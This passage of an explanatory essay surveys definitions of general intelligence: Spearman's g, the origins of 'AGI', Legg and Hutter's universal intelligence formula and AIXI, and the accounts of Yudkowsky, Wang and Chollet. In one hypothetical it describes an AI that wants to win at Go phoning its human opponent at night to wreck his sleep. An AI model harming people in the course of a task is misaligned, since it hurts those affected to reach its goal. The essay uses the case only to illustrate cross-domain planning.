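# What counts as general intelligence: achieving goals across domains, gaps in knowledge, and the threat from human-level AI

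## The question and the terms it needs

General intelligence is roughly intelligence that works across many domains. A domain is a set of problems that share subject matter and skills, such as chess, cooking or organic chemistry. Almost everyone agrees that humans have general intelligence and a chess program does not. Beyond that, AI researchers, psychologists and philosophers disagree about what the phrase means. The disagreement matters because some of them argue that a machine with general intelligence could endanger humanity.

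A real machine shows how the dispute arises. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, described a language model, which is a program that learns from a mass of text to predict how text continues. Theirs learned its English only from writing published before 1931: about 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. The model can hold a conversation. On basic language understanding and numeracy it does about as well as a twin of the same design that learned from the modern web. But it knows nothing of digital computers. Alan Turing's founding paper on computation came out in 1936, and programming languages came later still. (The seal leaks a little. Some later text slipped past the filter, and the model knows of the United Nations.)

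One observer concludes that the model is not generally intelligent, because it knows nothing about programming, a whole field of human competence. Another disagrees, arguing that a well-read lawyer in 1930 also knew nothing about programming, yet nobody would deny that the lawyer was generally intelligent. The second observer would judge the model by whether it could learn to program.

Levine and colleagues tried a version of that test. They gave a series of these models exercises in Python, a modern programming language, with a few working functions as examples and 100 attempts at each exercise. The models solved a small share of the exercises, and every correct answer was either a single simple line or a slight change to one of the examples. In one exercise, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder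 by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Models trained on the web did far better, though the pre-1931 models improve slowly as they grow.

That is weak evidence of an ability to learn, and the first observer may well be right that this model lacks general intelligence. But a system can lack it for many reasons, and the two observers disagree about whether ignorance of a field is one of them.

### Agents, goals and kinds of AI

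Most definitions of general intelligence start from the idea of an agent, which is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with. It responds to the agent's actions and determines how well the agent does. A goal here is the outcome towards which the agent's actions tend, so a chess program has the goal of checkmate whether or not it wants anything.

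*Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026), a study of how language models cope with programming languages unfamiliar to them, has a set-up that contains all three. The agent is a language model, and its goal is a working solution to a programming problem. The environment consists of the official documentation of the unfamiliar language and a system that runs code. At each step the agent takes an action, such as running a draft, and receives an observation in return. The state of the process at step *t* is the original query *Q* together with everything that has happened since:

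*s*ₜ = (*Q*, (*a*₀, *o*₀), (*a*₁, *o*₁), …, (*a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁))

Here each *a* is an action and each *o* is the observation that followed it. The agent's policy is the rule that takes this history as input and outputs the next action. The growing history holds whatever the agent learns about the new language during the task.

Narrow AI performs well in one domain or a few and cannot extend itself to others. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence, under whichever definition is being used. A machine that could learn both bookkeeping and marine biology from scratch would be a candidate. Human-level AI is a machine about as capable as humans at cognitive tasks. Such a machine could, for instance, do any desk job roughly as well as the person who now holds it. Superintelligence,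 as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A machine that far outperformed the best people in every field, including physics, military command and fiction writing, would qualify.

Writers often use AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence interchangeably. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website of the US Marine Corps University, defines superintelligence in nearly Bostrom's words and then treats "artificial general intelligence" as another name for it. But how capable a system is and how widely its capability extends are separate matters, as Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* in September 2026. Calculators are superhuman but narrow. The first large language models could barely write a sentence, yet they were general in the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas,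 a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed. A machine that was slower and clumsier than a person at everything it did, but could learn almost any subject from scratch, would also be general without being human-level. Generality and human-level ability are easy to confuse because humans were for a long time the only clear example of general intelligence.

### Two things called general intelligence

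Psychologists used the phrase "general intelligence" first, with a different meaning. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared the examination results of boys at a preparatory school, after adjusting their ranks for age. He used correlations to measure whether boys who did well in one subject also did well in the others. A correlation of 1 means that the boys' standing in one subject matches their standing in the other perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that their standing in one doesn't help predict their standing in the other.

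| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – |

("English" here covers all the lessons that the school taught in English, including history, geography and scripture.)

Every correlation is positive and most are large. The square of the correlation gives the share of variation that two subjects have in common, so French and English, at 0.67, share about 45 per cent. Even musical talent and the ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart correlated positively with school marks. Spearman concluded that all these activities draw on one common function and that each also draws on something specific to it. He estimated that French was 84 parts common function to 16 parts specific, while music was about half and half.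 These are tendencies across a group, and individuals depart from them. Spearman noted that the best musician in the school was far from the top intellectually.

Psychologists now call the common factor *g*. If *g* alone were responsible for the correlations, the correlation between any two subjects would equal the product of each subject's own correlation with *g*:

*r*(French, English) = *r*(French, *g*) × *r*(English, *g*)

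In a modern factor analysis of Spearman's figures, French has a loading of 0.88 on the general factor and English has 0.80. Their product predicts a correlation of about 0.71 between the two, a fair fit to the 0.67 he observed. This fit does not prove that a single mental power exists, because Godfrey Thomson, an early critic, showed that the same pattern can arise when each test draws on its own sample of many small, independent abilities.

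AI researchers mostly use "general intelligence" differently, to mean the breadth of ability that separates humans from other animals and from a chess program. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. Humans have neither instinct, but they can learn to build both, and also to practise law and land probes on Mars. The question is what a mind needs to do so many different things.

Spearman's table cannot answer this question, however well established *g* may be, because correlations depend only on differences between the boys. Adding ten marks to every boy's French paper would not change any correlation in the table, since *r*(*X* + *c*, *Y*) = *r*(*X*, *Y*) for any constant *c*. An ability that all the boys have equally therefore has no effect on the results. All of them could speak and learn from books, while no chimpanzee could have sat the examinations. Most of what explains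 this gap was common to all the boys, so Spearman's method cannot detect it.

Either of the two notions can also apply without the other. Suppose someone installs the same chess program on thirty-three computers of different speeds and scores each computer on openings, endgames and tactical puzzles. The faster computers would tend to do better on all three, so the scores would correlate and a statistician would extract a strong general factor, processor speed, even though none of the computers could do anything except play chess. Conversely, a population of equally gifted polymaths would yield no general factor, because they would not differ in ability.

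Psychologists have made related points about humans. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* reports that virtually all the evidence for a hierarchy of abilities with *g* at the top comes from comparisons between people, and that the ups and downs in a single person's performance follow a different pattern. *Evolutionary and differential psychology* describes *g* as a construct that researchers introduced with few or no explanatory tasks in mind. Spearman himself put the nature of his common function outside the scope of his work.

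So *g* is at most weak evidence about breadth. If human minds were bundles of unconnected skills, one might expect the correlations to be lower than they are. Comparing species gives much better evidence, since humans outdo chimpanzees in so many fields at once, including fields that evolution cannot have prepared them for.

### How "AGI" got its name, and why its definitions now conflict

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, was worried about arms races. He used the phrase for AI systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human in almost any industrial or military operation. They need not resemble a brain or be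 conscious. Gubrud added that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability, because it would not tire and its makers could copy it without twenty years of schooling.

The paper had little influence on the vocabulary. The term spread from a second, independent coinage, which Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", a title Goertzel thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". "Strong AI" was already in use, but its opposite, "weak AI", seemed rude to the builders of good chess computers, and philosophers used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel counts it in favour of "AGI" that the name recalls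 the *g* factor, though *g* has little to do with the breadth of a machine.

Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, wanted to distinguish the field from ordinary AI research, which mostly had narrower aims. Their loose definition, quoted in a 2024 TRT World article, requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system "didn't know about at the time of their creation". The last requirement matters for the case of the pre-1931 model, because a system that must learn new kinds of problem after its creation starts out ignorant of them. The definition that launched the field therefore allows an AGI some ignorance.

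Legg and Marcus Hutter instead defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

For years, the choice among these definitions made no practical difference. Deep Blue, for example, met none of them, because it could not learn a new kind of problem, reason with general knowledge or do most people's jobs. Bostrom told TRT World that the differences "didn't matter much" while AGI was far off, but that they become visible as it gets closer.

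Differences between definitions of AGI matter once a system passes some tests and fails others. Suppose a system beats most graduates in written examinations but retains nothing from one day to the next. Someone who defines AGI by test performance would call it AGI, while someone who requires the ability to build up new skills would not. Someone who defines AGI by economic work would want to see whether employers can replace their staff with it. All three could agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

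Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested one such case, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on performance. It did not hold under definitions based on a psychometric profile or on skill at learning new tasks, and it could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing labour. A single author did the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so newer systems might change some of the results. Aguilera Briones's explanation for the split is that the definitions measure different quantities, so better data about one will not settle another. This explanation does not depend on the scores. In September 2026, when OpenAI suggested that AGI might have arrived with its model Astra, Musser wrote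 that some older definitions had been met years before, while by others current systems still lacked essential faculties.

The two observers of the pre-1931 model therefore cannot settle their disagreement by testing the model further. They first have to decide whether generality means success in many environments, the ability to learn new domains, or matching human performance. Until they do, they cannot say whether a gap in knowledge, meaning the lack of knowledge that a system could still acquire, rules out generality, or whether some kinds of ignorance are worse than others. Their answers also affect the argument that AI at or above human level threatens humanity. If that argument requires a machine that can learn whatever it needs to achieve its goals, a list of what the machine does not know today offers little reassurance. The argument may also be invalid if the meaning of "intelligence"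 changes unnoticed from one step to the next.

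## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) says that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Shane Legg, who proposed the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, also turned this definition into a formula. The formula can be used to calculate how much ignorance of a domain lowers an agent's score, which is usually only a little. One drawback is that an agent that does one simple thing well can sometimes outscore an agent with broader abilities.

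### How they arrived at it

The definition distils many older ones. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71, of which 18 came from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Three features recur: intelligence is a property of an agent interacting with an environment, it involves success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Learning, planning and abstract reasoning don't appear in the final wording because Legg and Hutter regard them as means to success. The definition still covers them, since an agent without them would fail in many environments. It also allows for useful capacities that humans lack.

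Not all of the 71 definitions fit this view. *Universal Intelligence* starts its argument from ten that Legg and Hutter chose because they take a similar view. The psychologist V. A. C. Henmon instead defined intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", which makes people less intelligent to the extent that they are ignorant of a field. Legg and Hutter asked whether a library would then be intelligent, and answered that knowledge counts only if an agent can use it. They also thought that if the capacity to learn is what matters, it is a mistake to call people unintelligent because they had little schooling.

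Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence is the ability to adapt as quickly as the problem allows. Solving a hard problem is not enough to show this ability, because someone who solves it at once may have seen it before, and someone who first tries a vast number of answers may only be patient.

### The formula, term by term

An agent needs some way to find out what its goal is. You can explain a goal in words to a person, but not to a dog or a simple program. Legg and Hutter therefore used rewards, as animal trainers do. This is also the standard set-up in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI. At every step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, and has to discover what earns it.

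In one example, an agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. It then sees the coins and receives a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, a good agent notices after a few rounds and changes its guess.

*V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on when the rewards are added up. If one agent earns 0.9 at every step, while another spends 80 steps exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 at every step, the first has 90 after 100 steps and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at step 640 and stays ahead from then on. A common solution is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but an agent that discounts by 5 per cent a step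 hardly looks more than 20 steps ahead, and some tasks need more foresight. Legg and Hutter instead included only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. *V* then lies between 0 and 1, and an agent that starts out ignorant but learns fast loses only the reward it misses while learning.

The next step is to combine the results from all environments. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight than complex ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. When asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next number is 58. People prefer 10 because the rule behind it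 is simpler.

Kolmogorov complexity makes "simpler" exact. The complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it on a chosen computer, the reference machine. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, since a short loop prints them all. A long string of coin-flip results almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Likewise, the complexity *K*(*μ*) of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment of complexity *K* has weight 2^(−*K*). The intelligence of an agent is then

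Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where Υ is the Greek capital upsilon and the sum runs over every computable environment, meaning every environment that a program can simulate, including those that involve chance. Legg and Hutter left out the rest because no computer could ever test an agent in them. They didn't think this much of a sacrifice, as no known law of physics is uncomputable in their sense.

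Complexity is not the same as difficulty. An environment may be enormously intricate and still pay the full reward whatever the agent does.

Deep Blue, the chess computer, has a very low Υ because chess is complex enough to carry little weight and the machine gets almost no reward in other environments. A simple learner scores higher if it records how much reward each action has brought after each observation, then picks the action with the best record 90 per cent of the time and acts at random otherwise. A version that remembers more of the past does better still, and so does one that plans ahead. In a simulated playground, for example, an agent gets a small reward for each step it rests at the bottom of the slide. Climbing brings no reward until the agent slides down, when it gets a much larger one. A learner that looks only one step ahead rests at the bottom except when it climbs by chance.

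Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would rank on this scale. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and they thought it possible that some learning algorithms would do about as well as humans. The formula does not guarantee humans a high rank, which is a little surprising because they are the standard example of general intelligence.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

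The agent that maximises Υ is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter xi, his symbol for a weighted mixture of all environments. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about which one it is in, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lower the rest. It then considers every possible course of future events under the remaining hypotheses and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI doesn't need to be told when to explore, because it explores when it expects the information to increase its total reward and stops once it is sure enough of its surroundings (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*).

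AIXI gets the most reward on the weighted average across environments, but not in every environment, and a specialist may well beat it at the task the specialist was built for. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, add that because AIXI is a learning procedure, the fair comparison is with the method that trained a language model, not with the finished model, unless AIXI has seen the same training data. The specialised system might still win on a narrow set of tests, but AIXI must eventually overtake it as the set widens.

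AIXI, the most intelligent possible agent by this definition, starts with only its initial probabilities and no knowledge of chess, chemistry, English or any other domain that humans care about. So under this definition, ignorance of a domain is not enough to make an agent non-general.

### What a gap costs

To see how the sum works, suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits. Their weights are 2⁻² = 1/4, 2⁻⁴ = 1/16 and 2⁻⁶ = 1/64.

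| Agent | Reward at 2 bits | Reward at 4 bits | Reward at 6 bits | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | about 0.197 |
| Able agent, no gap | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2625 |
| Able agent, gap at 6 bits | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Able agent, gap at 2 bits | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0625 |

The able agent that earns nothing in the 6-bit environment scores 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.25. Without that gap, it would score 0.8 × 1/64 = 0.0125 more. A gap in knowledge therefore lowers the agent's score but does not disqualify it, because the formula has no pass mark.

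The loss depends on where the gap is. The same agent loses 0.2 if it fails totally in the 2-bit environment, which is sixteen times as much. An agent can never lose more than 2^(−*K*) by failing in an environment of complexity *K*, so failures in complex environments matter very little. If the shortest description of an environment is 1,000 bits long, the most an agent can lose there is less than 1 divided by 10³⁰¹. A domain such as organic chemistry includes many environments, so the losses add up, but each is tiny. An agent that cannot learn at all does much worse, because it loses reward almost everywhere, including in simple environments with heavy weights.

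The table also shows that the sum does not always favour breadth. The specialist beats the generalist even though it fails completely in two of the three environments. The environment where it succeeds has a weight of 16/64, while the other two have a combined weight of 5/64. A generalist that scored equally in all three would need more than 16/21, or about 0.76, in each to beat the specialist.

Legg and Hutter can reply that real specialists are like Deep Blue, which excels at something complex that therefore has little weight in the score. That is fair, but the same weighting creates another problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The exact cut-off varies with the reference machine, but one must exist because the weights add up to no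 more than 1, so beyond some level of complexity the remaining environments contribute next to nothing. The informal definition's "wide range of environments" suggests variety, but in the formula it comes closer to meaning the simple environments, plus a great many complex ones with very little weight. Whether an agent is ignorant of chemistry or has mastered it therefore makes almost no difference to its score.

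### Economy of resources, and Russell's version

Legg and Hutter's formula does not include the amount of computation an agent uses. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They accepted that even an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would count as highly intelligent if it worked in enough environments.

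Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, prefers to define intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation means steering events towards outcomes that the agent ranks highly, and its power depends on how rare those outcomes are. If only one possible outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one the agent achieved, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimisation, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. "Cross-domain" excludes a chess program, which can choose moves but can't stop an opponent from physically removing its queen. "Efficient" excludes natural selection, which produced bees, beavers and humans but needed billions of years of trial and error.

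To allow for such waste, Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used, and some later writers adopted this fraction as their definition. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the division makes little sense, and Yudkowsky, in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, conceded that it was "handwaving". If one mind gets 40 bits of optimisation out of a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits out of two trillion, the fractions are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed. Yudkowsky was willing to settle for a partial ranking, in which one system is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources.

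Measuring difficulty in bits is itself open to question. A reader of the essay proposed the task of writing ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success takes 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. Writing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song takes fewer bits, because many songs are pleasant, yet it is plainly harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only to someone who spots the short program that solves it, and that it would be harder for a blind searcher. That seems right, but it means the number of bits does not match what people ordinarily mean by difficulty.

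Legg and Hutter considered it either superfluous or wrong to mention limited resources in a definition of intelligence. If resources are limited, a wasteful agent will perform badly anyway, and if they aren't, it would be odd to deny that an unbelievably powerful machine was intelligent. But in their own framework the environment waits for the agent's next move, however long the agent computes, so wasted computation doesn't lower the score. The score does reflect how efficiently an agent learns from evidence, since slow learners miss reward. The AI researcher François Chollet objects that a measure of skill should also take account of how much prior experience went into it. This dispute over resources matters little for gaps in knowledge, because an agent can be very efficient and still know nothing of chemistry.

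Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, defines intelligence more plainly: an entity is intelligent, roughly, to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its goals, given what it has perceived. This definition doesn't require success across a range of domains, so a chess program is intelligent at chess, and generality has to be added as a separate requirement. Legg and Hutter use a story to show why the words "likely" and "given what it has perceived" matter. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" Whoever answers "yes" gets the note. After twelve rounds, any intelligent player is answering "yes" every time. On the thirteenth, the man responds to "yes" by pulling out a gun and shooting the player. A player who wasn't intelligent enough to notice the pattern might answer "no" and live, but only by luck. All these definitions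 are about expected success, which can differ from success in a particular case.

### Nobody can compute the score

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable because no program can find the shortest program for every string. Υ and AIXI can therefore only be approximated in software. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition of intelligence differs from a test of it. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without significant regularity, even though no finite set of tests can establish that a sequence has none. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

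The reply is sound, and the practical difficulty may not be hopeless. A tester could generate programs at random, run the agent in the environment each one describes, and weight the results by program length. Legg and Hutter suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with computable measures that count a program's running time as well as its length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) is a preliminary study of whether the score could serve as a practical metric for real agents. Genewein and colleagues do not use the score literally. They use it as formal support for the idea that intelligence is a continuum on which human-level AGI and superintelligence are regions, and they compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which is not by itself a guide to building an engine. The formula cannot settle whether the language model trained on pre-1931 text is generally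 intelligent, but it does indicate what sort of evidence would count.

### The score depends on the reference machine

An environment's complexity depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. This is often harmless, since any general-purpose computer can run another's programs through a translator, so changing the machine shifts complexities by no more than a fixed number of bits. But each bit of change doubles or halves an environment's weight. Suppose a different reference machine gives the three environments in the toy case complexities of 6, 4 and 2 bits. The specialist's score falls from 0.25 to about 0.016, and the score of the able agent with a gap in the last environment falls from 0.25 to 0.0625. The generalist still scores 0.197 and is now well ahead of both, though none of the agents has changed.

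Legg and Hutter knew of the problem in 2007 and expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that it can be severe. One of their constructions uses an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If the weights give this environment 99 per cent of the total, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

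Another construction makes AIXI fail through its own prior. It takes any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and assigns a high initial probability to an environment that looks ordinary while the agent follows the policy but gives no more reward once the agent departs from it. As long as AIXI follows the policy, its observations fit this environment as well as an ordinary one, so its belief in the punishment never weakens. It could test that belief only by risking the punishment. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. If the policy predicts one binary digit in three correctly, AIXI will keep predicting one in three, though it could get half right by tossing a coin. With a dogmatic prior for a bad enough policy, AIXI scores close to the lowest possible value on an ordinary reference machine, and doing nothing scores close to the highest on a suitably contrived one.

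Part of this trouble comes from AIXI's reluctance to explore, which designers can correct. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts on it for a while. This fixes the agent but not the score, which would need a reference machine that is natural in some objective sense, and nobody has found one. Leike and Hutter considered allowing only machines with short translators to and from an agreed machine. This would limit the bias, but someone would still have to choose the agreed machine. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

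*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. Legg and Hutter's evidence from intelligence tests is weak. People continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, which shows that they share a sense of which patterns are simple. It doesn't show which reference machine captures that sense, or that ability in simple environments should dominate a measure of intelligence.

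These results rule out giving every agent a single objective score. They don't undermine the informal definition, which never specified how to weigh one environment against another, but they do limit what can be said about gaps in knowledge. Whether ignorance of chemistry is trivial or serious depends on how much weight chemistry gets, and mathematics alone can't determine that. Genewein and colleagues mention the option of restricting the sum to tasks of current or future human interest, or just giving those tasks more weight. Either change would make chemistry count for far more, but a strict restriction would also invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI.

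### Whose goal is it?

In the formula, the environment supplies the reward, so the goal is part of the environment too. This is an odd way to model people, because the pain of touching a hot stove arises in the person, not in the stove. Legg and Hutter admitted that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. They did not want to give the agent full control of its reward, because a perfect agent would then award itself the maximum at every step, much as a person might take drugs.

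The simplification seems fixable. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a broad class of utility functions, which assign a value directly to the agent's history of actions and observations, and proves that an optimal policy still exists. With either rewards or utility functions, the definition covers how well an agent achieves a goal but not whether the goal is good. The argument about existential risk relies on this feature of the definition.

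Separating the goal from the agent causes more trouble with motivation. Suppose a child could easily solve a puzzle but doesn't care about it and looks out of the window. The formula includes only actions and rewards, so on this puzzle the child scores the same as one who could never have solved it. Psychologists have usually wanted to avoid that result. Cyril Burt, whose definition is among Legg and Hutter's 71, tried to exclude "the effects of the child's zeal, interest, industry" from his measurements. Legg and Hutter answer that the intelligence of an agent with no wish to use it would be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

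That answer may hold for an agent that never pursues anything, but the child's ability is hidden only in this test. It shows when the child is offered a bar of chocolate for the solution, or plans a way out of school. One could amend the definition to count the reward that an agent would earn if it wanted the reward. The tester would then have to find out what the agent does want, and Yudkowsky, who hoped to compare minds with different goals without assuming those goals in advance, had no full method for doing so. The point has some practical importance for machines, because a low score would not prove that a system was weak. A highly capable system could score low if it was pursuing something other than the tester's reward.

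## Generality as the ability to learn new domains

In Legg and Hutter's formula, learning matters only because it brings an agent more reward. Other researchers call a system general if it can learn to perform well in many new domains, however little it can do today.

### Humans, chimpanzees and a Go program

Yudkowsky starts from the difference between humans and other animals. A human can look at a beehive and a beaver dam and imagine a giant dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Chimpanzees do nothing comparable, although they share about 95 per cent of their DNA with humans and have brains about a third the size of human brains. Yudkowsky uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever feature or features of the human brain let people learn a huge variety of domains that evolution did not prepare them for. He means that human ability applies far more widely than chimpanzee ability, not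 that humans can solve every problem.

Comparing humans with chimpanzees gives good evidence that human abilities share causes, but weaker evidence about what a single human mind can do. Nobody builds a space probe alone, and a person who grew up without language, schools or other people's discoveries would have a much smaller advantage over a chimpanzee. But chimpanzees raised in human homes did not learn algebra, so a good part of the difference must come from the learner rather than the upbringing.

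Yudkowsky also gives a more specific account, in which general intelligence is the ability to learn to model many domains and to make plans that work within and across them. Modeling a domain means being able to predict how different actions would turn out in it. His example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo plans only over legal moves on the board, but the final position in a real game also depends on how well the human opponent slept. A general AI with the goal of winning might phone Lee in the middle of the night so that he would play worse the next day. To think of this, it would have to learn several things that AlphaGo can't: that a human chooses the opposing moves, that humans play worse when they are tired, that a ringing phone wakes them, and that some internet services can place calls.

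The plan fails if the agent lacks any of the knowledge it requires, so knowing about telephones doesn't help an agent that has never learned about sleep. The example also shows why breadth is worth more than the sum of separate skills. Ten domains form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so an agent that doubles the number of domains it understands has roughly four times as many pairs to draw on for a plan that combines two domains.

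How quickly such an agent could learn new domains depends on how much domains have in common, which people disagree about. At one extreme, anyone who can drive a blue car can drive a red one, and at the other, a program that plays noughts and crosses is no closer to doing anything else. Yudkowsky expects most domains to have more in common than they seem to. An ancient Greek would have seen little likeness between captaining a ship and forging a sword, because he knew nothing of the brain regions that both skills use. This is a reasonable guess, but Go is a reason not to rely on it too much, since some serious forecasters wrongly expected superhuman play to require general AI.

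### Wang and Voss

Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions includes two from AI researchers who also put learning first. Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". For example, a doctor on a night shift may have to treat an illness she has never seen, relying on past experience because she lacks knowledge, time and equipment until the laboratory opens. A program that sorts a list of names has everything it needs, so by this definition sorting takes no intelligence, however fast the program is. AIXI, the highest scorer under Legg and Hutter's formula, doesn't qualify either, because it has unlimited computing power.

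Wang's definition therefore requires that a system lack some knowledge, because a system that already knew everything would have nothing to adapt to. The definition is less explicit about breadth, but Wang mostly addresses this by requiring the system to stay open to new tasks of any content at any time. Without that requirement, a system that adapted well within a single domain might seem to satisfy the definition.

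Peter Voss emphasizes breadth and describes general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything". Taken literally, that is too strong, since no finite machine could learn everything. In his fuller statement, he requires a system to acquire an extremely wide range of knowledge and skills on its own. Humans meet this requirement, but AlphaGo does not. Neither Wang nor Voss offers a way to measure how much better one learner is than another.

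### How to buy skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, tried to supply one. He first objected to the usual way of testing AI, which is to see whether a machine can beat people at a task such as chess. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that the person is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. The inference fails for a machine whose designers put the skill there. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell expected that a chess champion would need planning, analysis and several kinds of learning. Deep Blue won in 1997 by searching through moves. Its play mostly reflected its engineers' intelligence, and researchers learned very little about human thought from its victory.

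Developers can also produce skill by using more data. A program could store millions of game situations, each with a good response, and handle any new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. It could master any video game for which its makers could generate unlimited data, but it would have almost no ability to deal with anything new. Chollet thought the AI of 2019 was fairly similar. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years, but it could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

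To judge how well a system learns, one therefore needs to know not only how well it performs, but also how much it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the test differed from the practice.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks require it to generalise. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

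*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

A task can be anything that presents situations and scores the responses, such as chess or a video game. The measure averages over a chosen set of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. The threshold *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and *ω* is the value that people place on solving it. *C* is a curriculum, one possible course of training with its situations, responses and feedback, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system up to the threshold, so a learner that reaches it half the time receives half the credit.

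Chollet defines the other three quantities with Kolmogorov complexity, which Legg and Hutter also use for their weights. He expresses each quantity as a fraction of the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough.

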